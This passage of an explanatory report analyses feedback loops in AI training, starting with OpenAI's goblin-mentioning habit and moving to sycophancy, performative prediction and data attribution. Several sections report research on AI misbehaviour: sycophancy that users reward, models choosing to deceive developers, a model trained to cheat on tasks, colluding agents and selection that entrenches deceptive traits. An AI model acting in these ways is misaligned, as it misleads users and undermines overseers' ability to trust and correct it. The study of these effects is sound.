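Some of the affected models scored only slightly lower on general tests such as Arena-Hard, so a developer who relied on such tests could miss the problem. OpenAI's routine checks also failed to detect the goblin habit. OpenAI contrasts the habit with faults that show up as a sharp drop in an evaluation score or a spike in a training measurement.

### Transfer to other prompts

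OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to rollouts that had the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the habit was spreading beyond those rollouts, the investigators tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

Shared parameters could produce this pattern, as the one-parameter model from earlier shows. Suppose 0.8% of responses with the Nerdy prompt mention a goblin, and 0.01% of responses without it do (both figures are invented). If training adds 2.3 to θ in both cases, it multiplies both odds by about 10, and the rates become 7.5% and 0.1%. Almost all the additional mentions appear under the Nerdy prompt, but the relative increases are similar.

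This link has the most direct evidence of the three, because the investigators tracked both rates during training instead of comparing finished models. But anything else in the training that favoured creature words under every prompt would also have raised both rates together. A second run without the Nerdy reward would rule this out, and OpenAI does not report one. It says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the personality training.

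### Reuse of outputs in fine-tuning

Finally, a feedback loop reinforced the habit. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards contained creature words, so these words became more common in rollouts. OpenAI then used model-generated rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model even more likely to use creature words.

Investigators searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Human writers are unlikely to have independently favoured both ogres and pigeons, which suggests that models wrote much of this material. But OpenAI does not say what share of the examples contained the words, how many of those examples came from models, or whether the data for earlier models contained fewer.

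The search therefore shows that fine-tuning could have passed the habit on. To show that it did, and to what extent, OpenAI would have had to compare a model trained with these examples to one trained without them. It reports no experiment that isolates their effect.

### Whether the habit outlasted its cause

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. As a result, GPT-5.4 Thinking, a version of the model then in use, mentioned the creatures less often. The personality's prompt had therefore helped sustain the mentions in conversations that used it.

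The earlier proportions give a rough estimate of the expected fall. If Nerdy responses had mentioned goblins only as often as other responses did, total mentions would have been 33.3/97.5, or about 34%, of the actual number. Retiring the personality should therefore have removed about two-thirds of the mentions, assuming that the proportions for ChatGPT as a whole also held for this version.

GPT-5.5 then launched without the Nerdy personality, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. The personality consisted of a prompt that users could select and a reward that OpenAI applied during training. The launch confirms only that the prompt was gone, so the increase does not establish that the habit survived the removal of its cause.

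GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the source of the goblins, so it may have included the Nerdy reward. OpenAI says it removed the reward signal, but not whether it did so before, during or after that training. If the reward was still active, GPT-5.5 is not an example of persistence, because the original cause was still operating.

If the reward was absent, the habit could have reached GPT-5.5 by several routes:

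- **Fine-tuning examples.** Outputs from earlier models could have taught GPT-5.5 the habit afresh. They would then be an origin cause of the habit in GPT-5.5, even though they preserved it across the series of models.
- **Inherited parameters.** If OpenAI built GPT-5.5 by training an earlier model further, the habit might have survived through inertia. OpenAI does not describe the starting point.
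- **Preference data.** Answers with creature words may have been among the preferred examples. OpenAI mentions preference data as a possible route but reports a search of the SFT data only.

More than one of these could have operated at once, and the reward may have operated alongside them.

The increase from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 might seem to rule out simple copying, which keeps the expected share of a behaviour constant. But copying preserves the average over all the data, and the average can hide a large difference between prompts. Suppose a developer collects a random sample of ChatGPT responses in which 2.5% are Nerdy, deletes the system prompts and trains a new model on the rest of the text. Relative to ordinary responses, the sample mentions goblins

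0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × 78 ≈ 2.9

times as often. In the refitting model, where each model reproduces the rate in its training data exactly, the new model would mention goblins 2.9 times as often in ordinary conversations as its predecessor did, even though nothing had favoured them. There is no evidence that OpenAI mixed its data in this way. The calculation only means that a rise in ordinary conversations is not enough to show that the habit was reinforcing itself.

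The comparison between the models also relies on weekly averages from real use. If people brought different kinds of requests to GPT-5.5, that may explain part of the increase. To separate these possible causes, OpenAI would need to train versions of GPT-5.5 with and without the reward and the reused examples, and give them all the same prompts.

### Which cause each remedy addresses

OpenAI took four measures, and each acts at a different point.

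| Remedy | What it acts on | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | The prompt that drew out the habit in conversations | The tendency to mention creatures without that prompt |
| Removing the reward that favoured creature words | The apparent origin cause, in later training | Habits that models have already learned, and their stored outputs |
| Filtering examples with creature words out of the training data | The reuse of outputs, a possible maintaining cause | The habit in models that have already trained on the examples |
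| Adding an instruction to Codex | The words in Codex's output | The parameters, and so the habit wherever the instruction is missing |

Removing the reward does not make an existing model unlearn the words or stop a later model from learning them from stored outputs. If reusing those outputs does pass the habit on, they also need to be filtered. But a filter for only goblins and gremlins would have missed the raccoons and pigeons, and a filter for every animal would have removed legitimate mentions of frogs. Filtering can also leave traces of the removed words in a model that already has the habit, as Luo and colleagues found with expressions missing from their fine-tuning text.

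GPT-5.5's training had started before anyone knew what caused the goblin habit, and OpenAI's employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing the model in Codex. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction that forbade talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the request. Mother Jones credits Wired with first reporting the instruction, the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

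OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin-suppressing instructions, for users who want to see the creatures. Offering this makes sense only if the model still has the tendency and the instructions suppress it. If OpenAI trains later models on Codex outputs, the instructions could also affect those models, because the outputs will contain fewer creatures.

OpenAI combined these measures, so a later decline in goblins would not show which of them had worked. If the habit disappeared from a model trained without the reward and on filtered data, the reuse of outputs could still have been essential to its spread or have contributed nothing.

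### Traits that pass through filtered data

Filtering out creature words works only if those words carry the habit. A controlled study shows that a model can pass on a related trait through text that never mentions it, an effect called subliminal learning. Earlier work had found the effect with number sequences, computer code and mathematical reasoning. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) looked for it in ordinary sentences.

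The researchers used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, as both teacher and student. They gave the teacher a system prompt saying that it loved a particular animal, such as dolphins, and thought about it all the time. The teacher then paraphrased 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, producing 15 or 16 versions of each. Another model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words connected with the animal. They fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of these and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

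A second student, the control, learned from paraphrases written by a teacher without the system prompt. The student of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the control did. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles but only 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves, and the 3.6-point difference for owls could have been due to chance.

Gisler and colleagues also had the teachers paraphrase sentences that insulted their favourite animals. The dolphin-loving teacher's student still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often than the control, and the eagle-loving teacher's student chose eagles 12.8 points more often. Frequent mention of the animals cannot explain this, because the control students read insults about the same animals and showed no significant change from the original model.

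Both students trained on paraphrases of the same sentences, filtered in the same way, so the difference between them can reasonably be attributed to the teacher's preference, although the researchers cannot fully exclude subtle differences in meaning. OpenAI's investigation lacks this control. The goblin words were also visible in GPT-5.5's data, so the model could imitate them without any hidden signal.

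If the effect extends to verbal habits, deleting every example with a creature word might still leave some of the habit in the remaining text. The study gives limited grounds for expecting this, because it tested stated preferences in one small model, in a single round of training, and the trait came from a prompt instead of a reward. Evidence that such hidden signals pass between different kinds of model is mixed, so the outcome would depend heavily on how closely GPT-5.5 resembled the models that wrote its data.

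The training method may matter too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, a company that updates all of a model's parameters may face less risk. The paper also notes that OpenAI does not disclose how its public fine-tuning service works. Gisler and colleagues used that service, so their results cannot show whether the effect depends on LoRA.

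Gisler and colleagues suggest that, where hidden transmission is possible, developers record which model produced each piece of data and test that model directly for unwanted traits. A developer worried about goblins would then exclude all of an affected model's outputs, whether or not they mentioned a creature.

### Whether the habit declined in later models

No published count appears to show whether mentions of goblins became rarer in the models that followed GPT-5.5. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence available up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models from any of eight developers. In September, OpenAI published a note on how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna communicate, which covers stock terminology, awkward phrasing and unhelpful detail. Wu and colleagues point out that the note gives aims and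 selected examples but no general rate of verbal tics.

Small informal tests are not enough to show why the habit arose. The post *goblin mode 24 hours later*, on the forum LessWrong, reports a test run while the Codex instruction was attracting attention online. The test put several questions to five GPT models and collected ten answers to each. When asked to talk about fantasy and adventure without a system prompt, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. The post takes the results as evidence against the idea that training on feedback produced the habit.

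Ten answers are too few for that conclusion. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, a set of ten will contain no goblins about 90% of the time. Most of the questions also asked for a creature, a favourite word or an opinion of goblins, whereas the habit was to use creatures as metaphors for other things. According to the same post, LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, found evidence of the habit in its own traffic.

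A useful count would need to distinguish tics from ordinary uses. Wu and colleagues propose measuring both the share of responses that contain an expression and the share in which a reader judges it unnecessary. The second measure would exclude relevant mentions of frogs. They also recommend adjusting for length, because a goblin is more likely to appear in a longer answer.

The count should also be done without the instruction where possible, because a low rate with it in place could mean either that the model has changed or that the instruction is suppressing the habit. OpenAI's command makes this possible for GPT-5.5 in Codex. With 10,000 answers per model to the same prompts, a fall from 1% to 0.5% would be about four times the standard error of the difference, large enough to distinguish from chance.

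## Feedback through users, published text and developers' choices

OpenAI's models may have passed on their habit of mentioning goblins through fine-tuning data, which OpenAI controlled. Other feedback loops run outside the training process, where a developer may not notice them. Users can adapt to a habit and then reward it. Text by or about a model can enter the pretraining data of later models, and developers can keep a habit because customers, tests or products depend on it. A model's own aims could in principle also influence how it is trained, but none of these loops requires the model to have aims.

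### Users who adapt to a behaviour

In the user loop, people's ratings of a model's answers, choices between answers and repeat visits become training data. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to sycophancy, which they define as affirming what users have done. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. Those who got the sycophantic model rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

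If developers train on such ratings, sycophancy should spread. Cheng and colleagues infer this and did not retrain a model to test it. They also questioned people after a single conversation, so they found that people like agreement, but not whether exposure makes them like it more. A fixed preference works like the constant filter described earlier. Users' adaptation adds to that filter's effect only if exposure to a behaviour changes what they reward.

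Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe how exposure could change what users believe. In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 users estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes observations and also consults the AI, which learns from all the users. The users treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. If the AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁ and each user gives the AI's a weight of λ₂, one trip around the loop multiplies the repeated confidence by

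(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.08, the factor is 0.64, and early errors fade. With both weights at 0.12, the factor is 1.44, and confidence in early errors grows faster than new observations can correct them, so the group settles on a false value.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of this loop in WildChat, a year of logs from a site that gave people access to OpenAI's models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages across more than 700,000 conversations. The trend in variety turned downwards at all three switches to a newer model version that they could study. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. They call their evidence preliminary, and it covers what users wrote rather than which answers they rewarded. They do not know why the drops occurred.

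To break the user loop, a developer needs judgements that the model has not influenced, such as ratings from people who have never used it or checks on whether its advice worked. A developer can also overrule users' approval, as OpenAI did when it withdrew overly flattering updates. *Position* cites the withdrawal as a sign that training for short-term approval can work against users' longer-term interests.

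### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ. If the developer keeps collecting new data and refitting the model, each version is

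θ_next = the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_now).

A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model, because it is already the best fit to the data it brings about.

Suppose that users of the invented assistant come to expect what they are used to. If a share *p* of its answers end with a question, users want one in 4% + 0.8*p* of conversations, and the developer retrains the assistant to match:

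p′ = 0.04 + 0.8p.

The share is stable at 20%, because 4% + 0.8 × 20% = 20%. If it starts at 80%, it falls to 68% after one round and 26% after ten, and if it starts at 5%, it rises towards 20%. The bonus that once raised the share to 80% therefore has no lasting effect. The users' adaptation maintains 16 of the 20 percentage points, since the share would drop to 4% if users stopped adapting and wanted a question in only 4% of conversations.

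If users respond more strongly, the result of retraining can depend on the assistant's starting share. Suppose the rule is p′ = 1.5p − 0.2, with *p* kept between 0 and 1. An assistant that starts at 80% goes to 100% and stays there, while one that starts at 5% goes to 0%. A bonus that may have ended long ago can therefore determine the result, even with the same users and the same retraining. A share of exactly 40% is also stable, but retraining moves higher shares towards 100% and lower ones towards 0%. "Stable" here means only that retraining changes nothing, so the model need not return to that share after a disturbance.

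Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if a small change in the model has a sufficiently small effect on the data and the loss function is smooth and strongly curved. The stable point need not be the best outcome. In one of their examples, a model predicts a coin flip and its prediction shifts the coin's bias. For one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which is correct once the prediction has had its effect. If the model predicted 83% instead, the true probability would be 77%, so the prediction would be wrong. But its average squared error would be slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188), because the higher prediction makes the coin more predictable.

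A small influence that does not depend on the model can be enough to break a feedback loop. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, calls this a stable signal. If clicks on a video depend 90% on how highly the platform ranks it and 10% on its quality, each round of retraining removes a tenth of the remaining gap between ranking and quality, so about a tenth of the original gap is left after 22 rounds. Hardt shows that when the model's influence is even stronger, penalising large predictions can restore convergence, at least to the right ordering.

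These results assume that the best prediction changes roughly linearly with the deployed model. They do not guarantee that the stable signal is desirable. If people liked flattery before they used an assistant, that preference is a stable signal, and retraining on their approval would converge towards it.

### Text by and about models

Public web pages include text written by models and people's descriptions of models. Developers collect these pages for pretraining, so later models can be trained on both. A new model can pick up an earlier model's habits directly from its outputs, and may learn from the descriptions how an AI is expected to behave.

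In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of text about AI by pretraining four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AIs behave badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model scenarios with a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers. The synthetic documents covered only some of the scenarios.

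| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Only the good examples affected behaviour in scenarios they did not cover. Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, possibly because early exposure to a behaviour makes it easier to train away. Post-training can therefore reverse the effect of a feedback loop that passes through published text.

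The experiment tests only half of the loop, the effect of text on a model. The added documents described AIs in general, and the researchers had them written to match the test scenarios. To complete the loop, people would have to write enough about a model's behaviour to change its successors. News stories about goblins could in principle teach a later model that ChatGPT talks about goblins, but this is conjecture.

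Developers can weaken the loop by removing text from the training data or adding text to it. In one experiment, adding documents about well-behaved AIs worked better than removing text, and most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training.

Fresh human writing dilutes model-written text, but slowly if developers keep all the old text. Hardt works out the rate for a growing collection. Suppose a collection starts with 1,000 texts, 80% of which show some habit. Every round adds 500 new human texts, 5% of which show it, and 500 texts from a model trained on the whole collection. After ten rounds, 30% of the collection still shows the habit. If the developer trained only on each round's new texts, the share would be close to 5%. And if people pick up the habit from the models they use, even text they write themselves will bring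 it back into the training data.

### Behaviours that products and tests depend on

In the developer loop, products, tests and customers' routines come to depend on a model's habits. When a new model behaves differently, customers complain, tests fail and software breaks, so the developer trains the next model to behave like the old one. Suppose a company builds an app that shows a reply box whenever the assistant's answer ends with a question mark. Removing the questions would then break the app, even if they never made the assistant better. Constructive neutral evolution produces similar dependences. A release test that compares new answers with old ones could also preserve the habit. Developers could break this loop by changing the app or the test before changing the model.

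*Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026), an essay by the research organisation Forethought, argues that early choices about AI behaviour may be hard to reverse. It is mainly about model specs, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. Companies present these specs as provisional, and OpenAI's, for instance, is meant to apply only up to three months ahead. Forethought still expects them to influence much more powerful models, through four kinds of inertia. It uses "inertia" more broadly than this report does, since most of these pressures actively maintain a behaviour.

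| Kind of inertia | How it would preserve behaviour | Support in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | New models train on text by or about old ones | Experiments, though none measures the effect across a company's series of models |
| Institutional | Rewriting a spec means seeking agreement again, adapting training and risking unknown faults | General tendencies of large organisations |
| User and developer | People resist change, and software relies on existing behaviour | One case, OpenAI's difficulty in retiring GPT-4o, and comparisons with technical standards |
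| Norm-setting | The public notices and opposes departures from a known standard | A hypothetical example |

The best evidence is for direct inertia. In one experiment the essay describes, researchers prompted a model to look for ways to cheat on tasks, then kept only the attempts in which it did not cheat. A model trained on those attempts, without the prompt, still became more inclined to cheat. Forethought nevertheless thinks developers can probably overcome direct inertia in narrow, easily noticed behaviours by training against them. It expects general attitudes and goals to be harder to change, but offers no measurements.

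User and developer inertia could plausibly preserve a behaviour because products come to depend on it. Most models now refuse plainly harmful requests, so other companies build products without their own filters and would have to add them if a new model stopped refusing. Forethought acknowledges that this affects only existing uses of AI, and that the most important uses may not have begun. It calls the strength of norm-setting inertia "currently undetermined" and suggests that this inertia would mostly protect behaviour the public approves of, such as political impartiality.

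In the most speculative part of the argument, Forethought suggests that when AI systems are rapidly developing their own successors, people under pressure might apply the existing spec to each new model by default. Rules written for a modest system could then end up governing a far more capable one.

Forethought recommends preparing for change by writing alternative specs, building training data and tests for them, and trying them in limited releases. It also advises particular care when models gain a new ability for which no default exists yet. Its example is how an agent should treat people it doesn't work for. An AI that runs a vending machine may give one customer an absurdly good deal and bargain hard with the next.

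### Agents that learn after deployment

An agent is a model that acts in a series of steps, often using tools. Its behaviour can change without retraining if its prompt includes a record of what it has done. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the name for a shift in which an agent's own experience comes to outweigh its training.

In Han and colleagues' first experiment, agents solved mathematics problems either by reasoning alone, which lost them 0.2 points, or by running Python code, which lost them 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The agents could solve the easy problems without code, so reasoning alone earned 0.5 points more on those. On a hard problem, code gave a higher expected score if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers trained two versions of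 a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use code, one with DPO and one with GRPO. They then gave the agents up to five rounds of experience, mostly on easy problems, and tested them on 157 hard ones.

| Agent | Code use on hard problems, before → after | Accuracy on hard problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
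| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

The decline in code use is large, especially in the versions trained to use code. The changes in accuracy are less certain, because with 157 problems each figure has a standard error of about 4 points. Han and colleagues stress that the trained versions ended below the original model, but the differences are only 1.3 and 5.1 points. The agents carried a lesson from easy problems over to hard ones, where it probably reduced their reward, rather than finding a profitable way to break a rule. The "before" agents also had no history, so part of the drop may come from the longer prompt. Giving some agents an equally long history of hard problems would help separate the effect of prompt length from that of the lesson.

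In the second experiment, eight agents chose at the same time whether to collude, and all could see the results of earlier rounds. If enough of them colluded, their money grew by 20%. If too few did, those who had colluded lost 20%. When success required four colluders, 76.8% of untrained Qwen3-8B agents colluded at first, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. Over three rounds, collusion rose in settings that required two or four colluders. In settings that required six or eight, early failures reduced collusion, often almost to zero. Feedback from earlier rounds could therefore restore the trained behaviour as well as undermine it.

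"Collusion" may overstate what the agents did. In the example prompt that Han and colleagues publish, colluding means investing in a shared pool, which the prompt does not forbid. In a third experiment, agents bargained for six rounds on behalf of opposing groups. Untrained agents increasingly made proposals against their own side's interests, while agents trained with DPO rarely did so in any round. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's general conclusion that alignment training offers little protection.

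*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a related effect in a coding agent, which became less safe when its prompt included strategies drawn from its earlier work. In such cases the change persists because the record of earlier work stays in the prompt, so deleting that record should reverse it, unless the developer has since trained a model on what the agent did.

### Selection among whole models

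Developers also train several finished versions of a model, release one, discard the rest, and build the next model from the one they kept. This process resembles biological selection more closely than gradient training does, because developers choose among existing versions rather than calculate an improvement. They also keep or discard each version as a whole, including traits that nobody tested.

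Suppose the assistant's developer has withdrawn the bonus for closing questions and runs the same training three times with different random seeds. The three versions end 70%, 80% and 90% of their answers with a question. The average is still 80%, so training has not made the habit more common. But testers find the third version the most engaging, and the company uses it as the starting point for the next model. The rate has risen to 90% only because the company chose that version, so an engineer who examined the rewards and training data would find no reason for the increase.

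The resemblance to natural selection has limits. A company compares only a handful of versions, while natural selection acts on large populations, so chance affects the outcome more in the company's case. Developers can also reject a version for a fault they foresee, or copy a good feature from a competitor's model.

Choosing models by their test scores can preserve faults that the tests miss. Eicher (2026) studied this in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, using simulated models that each hold a set of "beliefs". Each belief has a test score and a separate value that represents its real effect on the world. Models with better test scores leave more copies in the next generation. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its score is positive but its value is negative.

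When scores and values are unrelated, a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive at the start. Selection favours beliefs with positive scores, and half of those are deceptive because their values are negative, so the deceptive share rises towards a half. It reached 35% on average in the simulations. When scores matched values perfectly, deceptive beliefs disappeared. In more complex versions, where beliefs could also mutate, deception fell significantly without a loss in test scores only when the tests adapted and the evaluators became better at judging value. Eicher's beliefs are just pairs of numbers, so the simulation shows how selection could entrench such faults over a series of models, but not how often it does.

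## Why feedback makes it hard to credit specific data or rewards

A developer who finds an unwanted habit in a model usually wants to know which training data or rewards produced it. Data attribution methods estimate how the trained model would differ if developers had removed or reweighted particular data. Most were designed for datasets that exist before training starts. If a model writes some of its own training data or influences what users ask for, removing an early example also changes the later data, and these methods can miss most of the example's effect.

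### Removing one example

The simplest method is leave-one-out retraining. The developer trains one model on all the data and another on all the data except one example, then compares them:

effect of the example = behaviour with it − behaviour without it.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) calls this the field's "conceptual gold standard". The main obstacle is the number of training runs it requires. Two runs on identical data produce slightly different models because of chance, so the developer has to average many runs to detect a small effect. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of these methods, the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the error the developer will accept. If 100 runs bring the error for a single example down to one percentage point, reaching a tenth of a point takes 10,000.

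Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. They calculate how the trained parameters would change if the example had slightly less weight in training, then extrapolate to a weight of zero. For instance, suppose a model summarises 100 numbers by their mean, which is 5, and one of the numbers is 25. Removing that number lowers the mean by 20/99, or 0.202, and the influence function estimates 20/100, or 0.200. The estimates are less accurate for large networks. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) cites evidence that practical influence calculations often approximate something other than the result of retraining.

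TracIn, another common method, follows the training run that actually took place. It looks at every step that used the example and estimates how much the example's part of that update changed the behaviour. Apart from the sign, the score is

sum over those steps of: learning rate × (gradient of the behaviour) · (gradient of the example's loss).

The dot is a product that is large when learning from the example moves the parameters in a direction that also changes the behaviour. In the one-parameter model from earlier, suppose half of the answers end with a question. An update that raises θ by 0.1 then raises that share by about 0.25 × 0.1, or 2.5 percentage points, and TracIn credits the example with that amount. The credit does not account for whether later training undid the change.

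All three methods assume that the rest of the training data would have been the same without the example. This is true for a fixed collection of human-written dialogues, but usually false for rollouts.

### When every example scores zero

Even with fixed data, leave-one-out scores can fail to reveal a cause. Suppose the invented assistant's fine-tuning data contain ten nearly identical dialogues that end with a question, and any one of them is enough to raise the share of closing questions from 5% to 80%. Removing one dialogue leaves nine, so the share doesn't change and each dialogue scores zero, even though removing all ten would lower the share by 75 percentage points.

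*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves a general version of this. If the data fall into groups, and training on any one member of a group has the same effect as training on the whole group, then every example in a group of two or more has a leave-one-out score of zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates the effect with a toy dataset of a few clusters, where only the point that forms a cluster by itself gets a nonzero score.

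Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the zeros. The developer imagines adding the examples one at a time, credits each with the change it causes when added, and averages that credit over all possible orders. Each of the ten dialogues is equally likely to be added first and cause the whole 75-point change, so each gets 7.5. The scores add up to 75 points, but a score of 7.5 no longer predicts the effect of removing that dialogue. The score also depends on how many equivalent dialogues there are, since twenty would get 3.75 each.

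Another solution is to remove groups of examples. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* adds a term for each pair of examples whose effects overlap. On six combinations of dataset and model, its estimates matched the results of retraining much more closely than those of earlier influence methods. Removing pairs is not always enough. If three dialogues can each teach the habit, removing any two has no effect, so the developer has to suspect all three before a removal test can reveal their influence.

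Scores can also be close to zero because the true effect is tiny. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) points out that removing one example among billions is unlikely to change a model measurably. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), researchers trained small networks on a dataset about concrete, leaving out single examples. Predictions varied so much from run to run that estimated and measured effects were almost uncorrelated. Averaging over a very large number of runs revealed slight differences, which the estimates did predict.

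Training a model on its own outputs makes both problems worse because it adds many similar examples. If 8,000 of 10,000 outputs end with a question, deleting one of those 8,000 lowers the share by 0.002 percentage points. Scoring each of the 8,000 this way would not show that together they maintain the habit.

### Frozen and regenerated data

To remove an event from a training history, a developer has to decide what happens to the data the model produced afterwards. In the frozen-data counterfactual, the developer trains on all the later data exactly as recorded. In the regenerated-data counterfactual, the changed model produces its later data anew. Rege calls the first "replay", a word engineers also use for training on stored data, and the second "conditional intervention".

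In the refitting model, each new model exactly reproduces the share of a behaviour in its training outputs, and a reward's eventual effect can be much larger than its immediate one. Suppose 40% of outputs show a behaviour, and a brief reward raises the share to 60%. Ten generations of sampling at temperature 0.8 then raise it to 97.8%. Without the reward, the same sampling would have lowered it from 40% to 2.2%.

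If the developer deletes the push but freezes the later data, 97.8% of the outputs in the last dataset still show the behaviour. The final model depends only on that dataset, so its share is also still 97.8%, and deleting the push has no effect. If the developer deletes the push and regenerates the later data, the share falls from 97.8% to 2.2%, a drop of about 96 percentage points. TracIn would attribute to the push roughly the 20 points it added at the time.

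Both counterfactual answers are correct because they concern different changes to history. The regenerated-data result shows that the behaviour would not have become common without the push, so the push is an origin cause. The frozen-data result shows that, once the last dataset exists, removing the push does not help a developer who is about to train on that dataset, who would have to replace the data instead. The developer would be wrong only to take the zero effect in the frozen-data result as evidence that the push played no part in the behaviour's history.

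The same choice arises with the goblin habit in OpenAI's models. Engineers could in principle remove the Nerdy reward and keep GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples, or remove the reward and also replace those examples with new ones written by models never trained with it. If the original examples passed on the habit, the first experiment would underestimate the reward's effect.

When an event happens also matters. In the refitting example, the same reward would have had far less effect after the ten generations than before them. Rege therefore assigns credit to a particular occurrence of a training example. An estimate of the example's general contribution would average over occasions that may have little in common.

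### Rege's decomposition

Rege proves that, for a small change in how much the model learns from an event, the full effect has two parts:

full effect = expected frozen-data effect + Σ (change in a future's probability × final behaviour in that future).

A "future" here means one complete record of the data that follow the event, and the sum runs over all possible records. The expected frozen-data effect is the change's effect on the model if the record stays the same, averaged over the records that ordinary training might produce. The other term, which Rege calls the future-law correction, accounts for how the changed model would make some records more likely and others less. When the data do not depend on the model, the correction is zero, so the usual attribution methods miss nothing. In the refitting model, the expected frozen-data effect is zero, and the correction makes up the whole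 effect.

The correction can be large only if the event changes the model in a way that lasts until the model produces new data, the change affects those data, and the differences in the data affect the final behaviour. For example, a model's closing questions could change what users write next without changing anything that later training rewards.

A developer might hope to work out the correction by running a great many frozen-data experiments. Rege rules this out in general with a small construction. In round one, every learner experiences the same event, which leaves its internal state at 0. If it had not learned from the event, the state would be −1. In round two, the environment supplies either a 1 or a 0, and the final model simply copies it. The probability of a 1 is

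σ(γ × state),

where γ measures how strongly the environment responds to the learner.

In ordinary training the state is 0, so the probability of a 1 is 50% whatever γ is, and logs from all these environments look the same. Frozen-data experiments also look the same, because the final model copies whatever the log contains and deleting the event never makes a difference. If the data is regenerated after the deletion, the probability of a 1 falls to 1.8% if γ is 4, stays at 50% if γ is 0, and rises to 98.2% if γ is −4. The same logs and frozen-data results are therefore compatible with a large fall, no change or a large rise.

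More logs of the same kind would not help, since none of them records how the environment responds to a different learner. Conversations with the invented assistant, which asks closing questions, don't show how users would react if it stopped asking them. To find out, a developer would need to have some users try a version without them.

### How the two answers can have opposite signs

The frozen-data effect can even point in the wrong direction. Rege proves this for a learner that chooses between two options, here called A and B, over two rounds. After a rewarded choice, the log-odds of that choice rise by

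learning rate / probability of the choice,

so a reward for an unlikely choice has a larger effect. An unrewarded choice changes nothing.

The learner starts with a 25% probability of choosing A. In the first round, it chooses A and receives a reward. At a learning rate of (ln 3)/4, or about 0.275, this reward raises the log-odds of A from −1.10 to 0 and its probability to 50%. In the second round, A always earns a reward, B almost always does, and the learning rate is above 1. The table uses 95% for B's chance of a reward and 1.5 for the learning rate.

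| Second round | Probability with the first reward | Probability without it | Final share of A with the first reward | Final share of A without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A, rewarded | 50% | 25% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Chooses B, rewarded | 47.5% | 71.25% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| Chooses B, unrewarded | 2.5% | 3.75% | 50% | 25% |

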